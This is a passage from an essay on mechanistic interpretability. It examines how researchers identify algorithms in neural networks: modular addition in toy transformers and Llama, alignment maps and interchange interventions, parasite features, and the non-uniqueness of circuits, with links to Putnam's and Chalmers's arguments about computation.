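The mathematics behind this is short. Before its ReLU, each unit holds approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts. This is a sum of one wave in a and one in b, and no combination of such sums gives cos w(a+b). If the two shifts are equal in every unit, the values form a disc. If they are unrelated, the values form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which nobody had reported for this task before. The shifts were mostly equal or close in transformers with either kind of attention. A plain network that received the two numbers side by side produced the torus.

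Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. If so, attention does not finish adding the angles before the ReLU units begin. This doesn't contradict the main result of Nanda and colleagues, who found the summed angles in the activations after the ReLU. Applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves produces products of them, so a unit can hold a plain sum before the ReLU and contribute to cos w(a+b) after it.

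The difference in outputs also remains, since Zhong's two networks still have distance irrelevances of 0.17 and 0.85, whatever happens inside them. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports distance irrelevances between 0.976 and 0.990 for networks with a modulus of 31, and adding the Pizza's terms to the Clock's barely improved the fit to their outputs. Such a high score supports the Clock's formula for the outputs but not its intermediate step, because the networks with a torus also show little dependence on a − b. The name "Clock" had covered both the formula and the intermediate step, and evidence for the formula had been taken as evidence for the step.

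Whether Model A and Model B run the same algorithm depends, as with Adam and gradient descent, on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. Both combine a few waves until only the right answer scores high everywhere, but the score drops steeply as a and b move apart only in Model A. Even Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the two architectures only *nearly* the same, and the small difference they measured between them over hundreds of runs was statistically significant.

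### Months in a language model

These networks all learned only arithmetic, but language models also do modular addition, for instance when asked which month comes six months after August. Earlier work had found that Llama-3.1-8B, a medium-sized model from Meta, represents both months and weekdays as points on a circle. Together with the results from the toy networks, this suggested the hypothesis that the model answers the question by moving six steps around the circle of months.

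Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Arithmetic in the Wild* with questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and with ordinary sums for comparison. For shifts of up to one full cycle, the model got 82% of the months right, 92% of the weekdays and 97% of the hours. They searched for small subspaces of the activations that hold the starting month, the shift and the answer, and checked them with interchange interventions. Just before the ReLU-like units of layer 18, swapping the starting month or the shift gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after these units, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and swapping the answer worked almost every time. Ordinary sums showed a similar pattern in the same layer.

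So layer 18 combines the two inputs, but it could do so by stepping around the circle of months. The alternative was that the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later turns 14 into February. Sums that lead to the same month can distinguish the two hypotheses. If the model steps around a circle of 12, sums of 3 and 15 should leave the same trace, since both mean March. They should leave different traces if it first adds in the ordinary way.

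Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activations from questions about months into prompts such as "a+b=". The model then produced the ordinary sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114 for 14. It never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15, which both correspond to March, produced different numbers. When the model had answered the original question incorrectly, as with twenty months after October, the copied activations still yielded the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of the interventions. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a question about months, made the model answer "February". For months, this worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly, and for all three kinds of question it worked at least 40% of the time.

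These swaps are stronger evidence than the high scores within each task, because the team fitted the subspaces to each task separately. The fitting therefore did not select for subspaces that would make a question about August produce the number 14. The team also looked for the circle of months at the position where the model does the sum, and could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. The circle exists at the word "August", as the earlier work had found, but the model doesn't add by moving around it.

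Llama adds with waves, as work on the toy networks had suggested, but the waves have periods suited to decimal numbers (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) instead of 7, 12 or 24. Feucht and colleagues traced much of the computation to 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's total. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other units in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 units divide into groups by period, and each group computes the remainder when the sum is divided by its period. If the sum is 14, the remainder is 0 for period 2 and 4 for period 5.

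*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) overstates the result by describing the mechanism as a "truly general and reliable algorithm" that can handle any kind of addition. That description is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 82% on months, where most errors occur when the answer runs past December. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only shifts forward in time, and they did not work out how the model turns 14 into February. They also suspect that they missed some units with long periods, because the remaining errors came mostly from sums of two large numbers.

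The finding that Llama first computes 14 ruled out a specific and plausible rival, as did the Pizza finding for networks with fixed attention and the disc finding for networks with ordinary attention. In each case, the two accounts predicted different measurements. Reading the table of scores as intersecting sets joined results that people already accepted, and its value lies in the accompanying predictions about frequencies. The representation account renamed the Clock for modular addition, but for shuffles it made a claim that Stander's team could test and dispute.

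## Trivial identifications

Some identifications are trivial because they could hardly have turned out false. One kind only restates how researchers picked an item out, as when "the refusal direction" is just their name for a dictionary entry. Another kind is a result that the method would have returned for almost any network. The second kind is harder to notice, since the claim may be true and precise, and hundreds of interventions may support it. By contrast, when researchers copied Llama's activations from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model could have failed to answer 14, and they would then have had to give up their hypothesis.

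### Queues, rocks and walls

Philosophers met this problem long before anyone tried to interpret neural networks. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know the structure of the physical world but little else about it. We know the pattern in which its parts are related, but not what the parts or the relations are. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that this is hardly any knowledge. Suppose someone says that five objects are related like people in a queue, but doesn't say which relation she means. We can number any five objects from 1 to 5, and the relation "has a lower number than" then puts them in a queue. Her statement is therefore true of any five objects, and tells us only that there are five. The claim that five stones form a queue by weight goes beyond structure because it names the relation, and it would be false if two of the stones weighed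 the same. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

In the 1960s Hilary Putnam suggested that a physical system carries out a computation if its states map onto the computation's states in the right order. In 1988 he showed that this condition is easy to meet. Suppose a program runs through the states A, B, A, B, A, B, A in seven minutes. A rock's exact physical state differs slightly in each of those minutes. If we define A as "any state the rock was in during minutes 1, 3, 5 and 7" and B as "any state it was in during minutes 2, 4 and 6", the rock has run the program. Putnam added that a system with inputs and outputs runs every program that would give the same outputs. John Searle claimed in 1990 that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

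David Chalmers replied in 1996 that such mappings cover only what the rock actually did. A program also determines what would have happened from other states, and nothing ensures that the rock would have gone from A to B if the minute had begun differently. He found that requiring a mapping to cover these other cases was still too weak for programs whose states have no parts, because a rock containing a clock and a dial could meet that requirement. He therefore also required the program's state to have several components, each matched to its own part of the physical system, and required these parts to affect one another as the components do.

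Geiger and colleagues build on this reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* by using interventions to test whether the parts depend on each other in the right way. A rock would presumably fail the 256 swaps that the pair-comparing network passes. But researchers usually apply an alignment map before they divide a network into parts, so the test is weak if the rules for choosing that map are loose.

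### A circuit that copies its answer

Geiger and colleagues compare the two-comparison algorithm with a circuit that shows what a map can do. In this circuit, D₁ is an unused record of the first pair, and D₂ is the final answer, which the output copies. No variable records whether the second pair is equal.

Still, anyone who knows D₁ and D₂ can work out whether the second pair is equal, because it is equal exactly when D₁ and D₂ have the same value:

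| D₁ (first pair equal?) | D₂ (final answer: same relation?) | Second pair equal? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

D₁ and the last column together also determine D₂, so replacing D₂ with the last column loses no information. This makes the replacement a legitimate alignment map. It turns the circuit into the two-comparison algorithm, with D₁ as B₁ and the last column as B₂.

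In a run where the first pair is equal and the second is not, D₁ is 1, D₂ is 0 and the answer is "different". Under the map, B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0. We then replace B₁ with 0, taken from a run whose first pair was unequal, and keep B₂ at 0. When we translate back, D₁ is 0 and D₂ must be 1, because B₂ is 0 only when D₁ and D₂ differ. The output copies D₂ and becomes "same", as the algorithm predicts for two unequal pairs.

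The match is exact, but changing B₁ while keeping B₂ fixed means changing D₁ and D₂ together, and only D₂ affects the output. The experimenter has overwritten the circuit's finished answer with the one the algorithm would have given.

### Any network and any algorithm

This circuit was built to make a point, and a reader might hope that trained networks rarely allow such tricks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that nearly all of them do. If alignment maps can be any invertible functions of a layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

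1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could list them as number 1, number 2 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough for each variable of the algorithm to have its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
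5. The network solves the task.

The hand-made pair-comparing network breaks the second assumption, because the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both leave H₁ and H₂ at 0. ReLU units often lose information this way, but Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely don't lose information, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail for language models with very large vocabularies, although earlier work suggests this is rare in practice. The theorem covers only swaps that use values from actual runs, including runs with earlier swaps, but these are the swaps researchers normally make.

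We can illustrate the proof with a hypothetical network for the pair-comparing task that has different activations for each of the 16 inputs. We number the inputs from 1 to 16 and choose a map that turns the activations for input 1 into a list beginning (1, 1), those for input 2 into a list beginning (2, 2), and so on. The first number stands for B₁, which we read by looking up whether the first pair of that input is equal. The second number is the spare.

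We swap B₁ from input 12 into a run on input 5. This gives (12, 5), which no ordinary run produces, since ordinary runs always have two equal numbers. We can therefore still choose which activations (12, 5) corresponds to. We can read the source and base inputs from the two numbers and use them to work out the algorithm's answer. We then pick some unused activations that make the network give this answer. The third assumption guarantees that suitable activations exist, and because small changes to them leave the answer the same, there are uncountably many. The swaps use only countably many, so some are always left. The full proof repeats this layer by layer.

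In effect, the map contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network only tells inputs apart and turns some activations into each answer. A researcher who counted the map as part of her explanation would see at once how long the explanation was, but the usual score doesn't include the map's length. Putnam's point about inputs and outputs applies again despite Chalmers's conditions, because the map determines what counts as a part.

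### Scores for networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues also report near-perfect matches for language models that can't do the task at all. The proof needs their fifth assumption, which these models seem to violate, only for runs without a swap. In those runs, translating the activations and then translating them back changes nothing, so the network gives its own answer, right or wrong. After a swap between two different inputs, the map can supply the answer.

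Suppose our network with 16 distinguishable inputs outputs "same" for every input, although some other activations would make it output "different". It is right half the time. There are 256 combinations of base and source. In 240 of these the two inputs differ, and the map can make the network's output match the algorithm's every time. In the other 16, the base and source are identical, so the network still outputs "same", which is right in 8 cases. Its interchange-intervention accuracy is therefore 248 out of 256, or 97%. The network doesn't implement the algorithm, since their outputs differ on half the inputs even without an intervention, but a reader who saw only the score would think it nearly did.

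In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues had to find maps by training. They used distributed alignment search, the method Geiger's group had used to find its rotation. The researcher first chooses how many coordinates of the translated activations will represent each variable, then makes many swaps and adjusts the map until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The team compared three kinds of map: no translation, a rotation (possibly with a reflection), and an invertible neural network, which they could make more powerful by adding layers.

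The first task was to compare two pairs of objects, where each object was a list of four numbers. The trained networks had three layers and were right more than 99% of the time. The apparent location of the comparisons depended on the choice of map. When the map was a rotation, the score for the two-comparison algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, and a researcher might conclude that the network had finished its separate comparisons by then. When the map was an invertible neural network, the score was close to perfect in every layer.

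The second task was to complete sentences like "Ana and Ben went to the market, and Ben gave a pear to". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and outputs the other name. The team tested it on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies from many stages of training.

| Network | Can it do the task? | Score with a powerful non-linear map |
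|---|---|---|
| Pair comparison, trained | yes, over 99% | close to perfect in every layer |
| Pair comparison, random weights | no | over 80% |
| Pythia, random weights, all sizes | no | 100% |
| Pythia with 31 or 70 million parameters, trained | no | lower than with random weights |
| Pythia with 410 million parameters, trained | yes | close to perfect |

The small models matched the algorithm better before training than after it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of small models bunch together late in training, which makes it harder for the map to extract the relevant information. If so, the score partly measures how easily a map can read the activations, regardless of how the network uses them.

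The non-linear results are still somewhat informative, because how complex a map must be to produce a match depends on what the model has learned, even where the best possible score does not. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers succeeded only later, and the score with rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

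The maps trained in these experiments differ from the one in the proof, which would need a separate entry for every swap and perfect knowledge of the network. Sutter and colleagues describe the proof's map as a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't show that training could find one. The trained maps worked on new sentences built from familiar names, so they weren't just lists of memorised swaps. For the random models, the map itself must have learned most of the task. The score was low when the test sentences contained only names absent from training.

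Training can also fail to find a map that should exist. A third algorithm for comparing pairs copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. It scored around 50%, which is chance, with all three kinds of map, even though the activations seem to contain the first object. Sutter and colleagues think their invertible network was too small to find the map. A low score may therefore mean that training failed, not that there is no map.

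### Restricting the maps

The most common response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. These can't store a lookup table, and with rotations the random Pythia models no longer match the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when researchers have reason to believe that the features they are looking for are linear. But some networks, including recurrent networks trained on sequences, appear to hold information in non-linear form, which researchers may miss if they allow only linear maps. If they allow any map, they will find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They admit that they can't formally justify their own preference for linear maps in the sentence task.

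Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself. They proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise or how long its description was, but never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

Even linear maps can mislead. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in which swapping activity along a single direction has the predicted effect for the wrong reason. A network with three units is enough to show it. On input x, let the units hold

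u₁ = x, u₂ = 0, u₃ = x

and let the output be 2u₂ + u₃. The output is always x, and it gets there through u₃. Nothing reads u₁, and u₂ is always 0. Now consider the direction halfway between u₁ and u₂. If the base input is −1 and the source is 1, swapping the activity along this direction adds 1 to both units. That leaves u₁ at 0 and u₂ at 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1, exactly as if we had replaced x itself. The same happens for any two inputs. An experimenter would conclude that this direction carries x to the output, although the swap never touched the unit that does.

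Makelov and colleagues called such directions unfaithful because they use the network's null space, the directions in which a change has no effect on later layers. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also lie partly in the null space. The hand-made pair-comparing network supports this reply. Its later layers depend only on the sum of H₁ and H₂, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect. Swapping the two units together often changes the difference between them as well as their sum, yet the claim that they compare the first pair is correct. Using the null space therefore does not by itself make an identification false.

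### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, offer a different diagnosis. They imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys", using a direction that encodes grammatical number. They add a unit that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and connect it to nothing, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. But with the right map, an experimenter can now appear to show that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

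A hypothetical model's relevant activations can be written as (gender, number), and the model chooses a plural verb when the number value is above 0. "The man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), so both get a singular verb. If we replace the activity of "the man" along the direction halfway between the two axes with that of "the woman", both values increase by 1. The result is (0, 0.5), so the model continues "the man" with "are".

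For any linear map, swapping one coordinate changes the activations according to

new state = base + [r · (source − base)] w

where r is the direction from which the map reads the coordinate and w is the direction in which it writes the change. For a rotation, r and w are the same. In the example, this means that no rotation can shift the number value by more than 1, so the trick would fail if both sentences started at −3. Other linear maps can read from one direction and write in another. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 4), the map reads a difference of 2 in gender and adds 8 to number, which takes −3 to 5.

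Sutter and colleagues generalise this with three definitions. A discriminative direction separates the inputs into two groups with a clear gap between them. A steering direction produces one kind of output when activity along it is high enough and another when that activity is low enough. A parasite feature is an apparent feature that an alignment map creates by linking a discriminative direction to a steering direction that is causally independent of it in the model. The circuit that copies its answer is an example, with D₁ as the discriminative direction and D₂ as the steering direction.

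They prove that a linear map can always make the link if the groups are far enough apart compared with the spread inside each group. Swaps between groups then change the output, while swaps within a group don't. Rotations can also make the link, under stricter conditions. The theorem as stated has a gap, because an unchanged output is correct only if the model already gave the algorithm's answer. In the gender example it doesn't, since a competent model never gives "the woman" a plural verb. In their gender experiment, they therefore counted a swap between two subjects of the same gender as successful if the output didn't change.

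They ran this experiment on a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Each map rotated all the activations and then applied a linear map to two coordinates, so it was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In most layers, the maps made gender control the verb. In another test, they trained a map to make the topic of a sentence control its sentiment. Swapping in the topic of a sentence about food or entertainment made the desired label, "positive" or "negative", on average 37 times more likely relative to the other, although the sentence's adjectives had not changed.

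Nobody would propose either of these as a real mechanism. The addition experiment is more worrying because it concerns a variable proposed as plausible in a benchmark for interpretability methods. In 27 + 64, the units digits add up to more than 9, so a person carries 1 to the tens. If Llama-3.1-8B stores this carry, replacing it with the 0 carried in 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't produce this effect, but the slightly more flexible maps could, most reliably in layer 20.

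Three further results suggest that this carry variable is a parasite. First, inputs with and without a carry differed along one diagonal of the map's two-dimensional plane, but the output changed when the team moved the activations along the other diagonal. For real subject-verb number agreement, the inputs lay in the regions that produced the matching outputs. Second, the team trained maps to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, instead of by 10. Every map worked at least 96.6% of the time, though no method of addition uses a carry to change the answer by 7. Third, erasing the plane reduced Llama's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

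The test with other numbers is the most persuasive because it shows that the method would have appeared to succeed whether or not the carry was real. It doesn't quite prove that the carry is unreal. Nor does the small effect of erasing the plane, since language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. But the result fits what Feucht and colleagues found in the same model. According to them, Llama adds with waves and computes the sum in layer 18. If this also holds for these prompts, a swap in layer 20 comes too late to affect a carry and can only change the finished answer.

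Rotations are not always safer, either. When the team repeated the gender experiment on GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation made the desired verb form about twelve times more likely relative to the other, and the more flexible map did no better. On Qwen2-1.5b, the more flexible map did clearly better. Restricting the maps excludes lookup tables, but it doesn't guarantee that a swap changes something the network uses.

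### Natural parts, content and explanation

Some philosophers answered Newman with the view, which David Lewis defended in the 1980s, that some properties and relations are more natural than others. On this view, "heavier than" is a natural relation, unlike "has a lower number on my list". A claim that certain objects form a queue under some natural relation could therefore be false. For networks, this means that only natural parts may stand for an algorithm's variables, but people disagree about which parts are natural. Some favour single units, others directions, and others curved surfaces in the space of activations.

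A causal standard seems more promising than a geometric one. H₁ and H₂ belong together because the next layer treats them identically, which anyone can check in the weights. The map can define a variable for whether D₁ and D₂ agree, but nothing in the copying circuit responds to it, so it isn't a natural variable of the circuit. The standard is harder to apply in a large network, because almost every direction has some small effect on later computation.

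Another proposal is to require that a variable have its content independently of the map. Carrying the right information isn't enough, since even the inert gender unit carries information about gender. Many philosophers hold that content also depends on how the system uses a state. But Geiger and colleagues point out that, on such views, what a state represents depends on which algorithm the system implements. If so, we can't settle the content before deciding which maps to allow, and lax rules about maps will produce too many representations as well as too many algorithms.

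The definition of parasite features has a similar weakness, because it leaves "causally independent" informal. The suggested test is that two features are independent if they are conceptually unrelated in the training data, since a competent model should process them separately. This is reasonable for gender and the number of a verb, but it would be a bad rule for a model that decides on loans, because a researcher may be looking for a link between gender and outcome that a competent model shouldn't have.

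One can also accept all these matches and deny that they explain much. On this view, the random Pythia models do implement the algorithm for completing sentences, at least whenever somebody intervenes, just as Putnam's rock runs its program. No definition has to change, but we learn very little from the fact that a network implements an algorithm unless we also know which maps the researcher allowed. If an algorithm matches every network that meets the five assumptions, we learn at most that this network meets them when we find that the algorithm matches it. Geiger and colleagues suggest using generalisation and prediction to decide which maps are worthwhile.

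On this view, a match can still be informative. Rotations match the sentence algorithm to the trained 410-million-parameter model but not to the same model with random weights, so that match depends on what the model learned. However, comparing against random weights doesn't reliably expose parasites, because training may have created the direction that steers the output. A better check for parasites is to search the same trained network for a variable that nobody thinks it uses, such as a carry that adds 7.

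## Non-unique identifications

An identification can pass that check and still have plausible competing explanations. Suppose two teams study the same network with the same tests. One reports that units 3 and 7 carry out one algorithm, the other that units 4 and 9 carry out a different one, and both accounts get a perfect score. Readers would have believed either account on its own, but if the two can't both be true, neither team can claim to have found *the* mechanism. Neither account need be trivial, since both may depend on the details of this network, and the tests may have ruled out thousands of alternatives without ruling out either one.

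### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this is in networks small enough to try a very large share of the candidates. Its main example is a network that learned XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Méloux et al. (2025) sort mechanistic interpretability methods into two strategies. In the "where-then-what" strategy, researchers look for a circuit that gives the right outputs on its own, then work out what each unit in it does. Several circuits might reproduce the behaviour, and one circuit might have several interpretations. In the "what-then-where" strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and look for units that match its variables under interchange interventions. Several algorithms might match the network, and one algorithm might match it in several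 places.

The answer to all four questions was yes. In a network with two hidden layers of three units, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly after the team removed the rest of the network. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations in which every unit acts as a logic gate such as AND or OR, for a total of 45,543. For the other strategy, the team listed 56 algorithms that build XOR from AND, OR and NOT in a network of this depth. They tested only two on this network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

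A made-up network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Its two hidden units and its output are

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)

Y = 3h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one 0, one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Each hidden unit takes three values, so we can set the threshold between "off" and "on" in two places. If every value above 0 counts as on, the unit is an OR gate. If only the highest value counts as on, it is an AND gate. XOR means "OR but not AND", so we can call h₁ the OR gate and h₂ the AND gate, or the other way round. Both interpretations fit every row of the table.

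An interchange intervention can distinguish them. We run the network on (0, 1) and replace h₂ with its value from (1, 1), which is 3. Y becomes 3 − 6 = −3, which counts as 0 because it is below 0.5. If h₂ is the AND gate, the swap turned it on, so the answer should change to 0. If h₂ is the OR gate, it was already on, so the answer should have stayed at 1. Only the interpretation with h₂ as the AND gate matches this result, and it also matches the results of every other swap.

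Some of the 45,543 interpretations may also have passed because the test was lenient. But the 159 matches had already passed the interchange test.

Méloux and colleagues also define "incompatible" broadly, to cover any two explanations that answer the same question using the same strategy but name different algorithms or different places in the network. Two circuits that differ by a single connection therefore count separately, so the 85 circuits are not necessarily 85 unrelated mechanisms.

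As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation.

Part of the cause is spare capacity. When networks with three units per layer had to learn up to four logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though it did not fall significantly further with five or six. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. A language model may therefore not have fewer competing explanations just because it has to learn a great deal.

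### Circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can run a search many times and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing D after A B C D … A B C. The team drew the tokens (words or pieces of words) from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control with a natural mixture. For each model and condition, they ran three searches with ACDC, a program that removes connections with little effect on the model's output, and obtained 75 circuits in total.

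The circuits looked specialised because their connections differed between bands and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections that the program had selected for only one band also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band also worked in place of those from another, and repeated searches within one band returned different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the mismatch "phantom specialization" and attribute it to the search. If two connections can each do the same job, the program can remove either of them but not both, and a tiny difference in the inputs may determine which one it removes.

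Finding no difference is informative only if the tests could have found one. The team therefore trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of these models, disabling components had already shown that copying and recall relied on different parts, and the tests detected this difference. In the Pythia models, the tests could still have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points, or differences inside a single component.

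Many studies do not detect any of this because, as a shortcut, they test a circuit with every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that the search rejected. In the Pythia experiments, keeping them all raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about GPT-2 small and the task of completing sentences like the one about Ana, Ben and the pear. Mahale varied the choices an analyst has to make, such as how to score connections, what to replace removed parts with, how to measure success and how strict a threshold to set. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 returned a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

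Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The most common statement, for 41% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers. The second most common, for 28%, attributed it to a few components in the late layers. The circuits also did not seem interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of the examples, compared with about 59.7% expected if their errors were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.015.

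These results conflict less than they seem to. The 75 Pythia circuits came from one program with the same settings for every band. Mahale's circuits came from many settings and ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. A third of them had ten connections, and circuits of the smallest sizes got only about half of the examples right. A circuit that barely does the task is not a serious alternative explanation of how the model does it. Across all circuits, 73% of pairs led to different statements, compared with 27% among circuits of the same size. Random circuits of matching size differed in 42% of pairs.

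Mahale points out that kappa stays near 0 at every size, including among large circuits that do the task well. But kappa compares only which examples the circuits get wrong. The largest circuits are right about 95% of the time, so two of them with unrelated errors would agree on 90.5% of the examples (0.95² + 0.05²). The reported agreement reaches about 92%. These circuits could work in the same way on most examples and fail on different ones because each lacks a different part. Testing this would require moving connections and activations between the circuits, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

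The Pythia study gives good evidence that one mechanism can produce many circuit diagrams. Mahale's study, which covers only one model and one task, gives good evidence that a diagram can depend heavily on which defensible settings are used, but weaker evidence that the model contains many mechanisms.

### Groups of neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, exhaustively tested small groups of neurons. The study began from a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which the model Qwen3-32B correctly answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King* but answers "Simba" when researchers remove 18 neurons. Yavuz asked whether such a demonstration needs the whole group, and whether removing other neurons would have the same effect.

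The experiments used three smaller models and 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question a model could answer, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 in the same way. Replacing all 12 made the model favour the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each produced this effect on their own.

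These separate subsets were common when the right answer had only a small lead in the model's output (13 of 15 cases) and rarer when it had a large one (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern is to be expected because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the balance by one point. If three points are enough to change the answer, any three neurons will do, and many of the 220 possible trios don't overlap. If it takes seven points, two separate subsets would need 14 neurons, more than the 12 available.

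The 17 cases therefore don't necessarily involve rival mechanisms. All the subsets fit the description "each of these neurons pushes the answer a little towards Simba", which is false of most neurons in the model.

### When two interpretations are the same

Counting rival interpretations requires a rule for when two descriptions are the same interpretation. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

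The two interpretations of the made-up XOR network both describe the algorithm "OR but not AND" and differ only in which unit plays which part. If either unit may play either part, exactly the same networks implement both, so they count as one interpretation. XOR can also be computed as "the first input but not the second, or the second but not the first". This algorithm is a different interpretation because the made-up network doesn't implement it in its hidden units. The units h₁ and h₂ treat the two inputs alike, so their values don't show which one is 1.

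The rule treats as equivalent some of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues count as incompatible, but how many depends on which alignment maps researchers allow. Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers allow any map, nearly every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. The rule then no longer distinguishes between the explanations. Whether two explanations are equivalent therefore always depends on the class of maps and the level of detail.

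Sun and Toneva define a distance between interpretations that are only roughly equivalent. It is the largest gap between any implementation of either interpretation and the nearest implementation of the other.

Nobody can list all implementations, so they estimate equivalence by comparing two networks directly, without interpreting either. They make variants of each network by altering components that play no part in the task. They then check whether the network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If both networks share an interpretation, this should be a coin toss. With p₁ and p₂ for how often each network is closer to its own variant, the score is

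congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

This is 1 if both probabilities are ½, and 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant.

They tested the score on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting network averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are. On the task of completing sentences with a name, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 with each other and Pythia models scored 0.92, but the score between the two families was 0.13. Earlier researchers had traced different circuits in the two families.

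Making the variants, however, requires knowing which components don't matter. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this information from published circuits. If those circuits depend on the analyst's settings as much as Mahale's did, the score may depend on those settings too.

### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. In some places, the salmon's brain activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested so many places that some were bound to appear predictive by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this.

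*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this to interpretability methods that find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. It distinguishes four ways an identification can fail. Estimation error means that the result changes with the sample of inputs or the random seed. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as a straight direction might if the network stores something along a curve. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between what researchers measured and what they claim.

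One of Yavuz's experiments produced such a mismatch. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to 0 reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to 0 had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons have nearly the same values for every question, so setting them to 0 measured the model's dependence on a roughly constant signal and did not show that they carry the answer.

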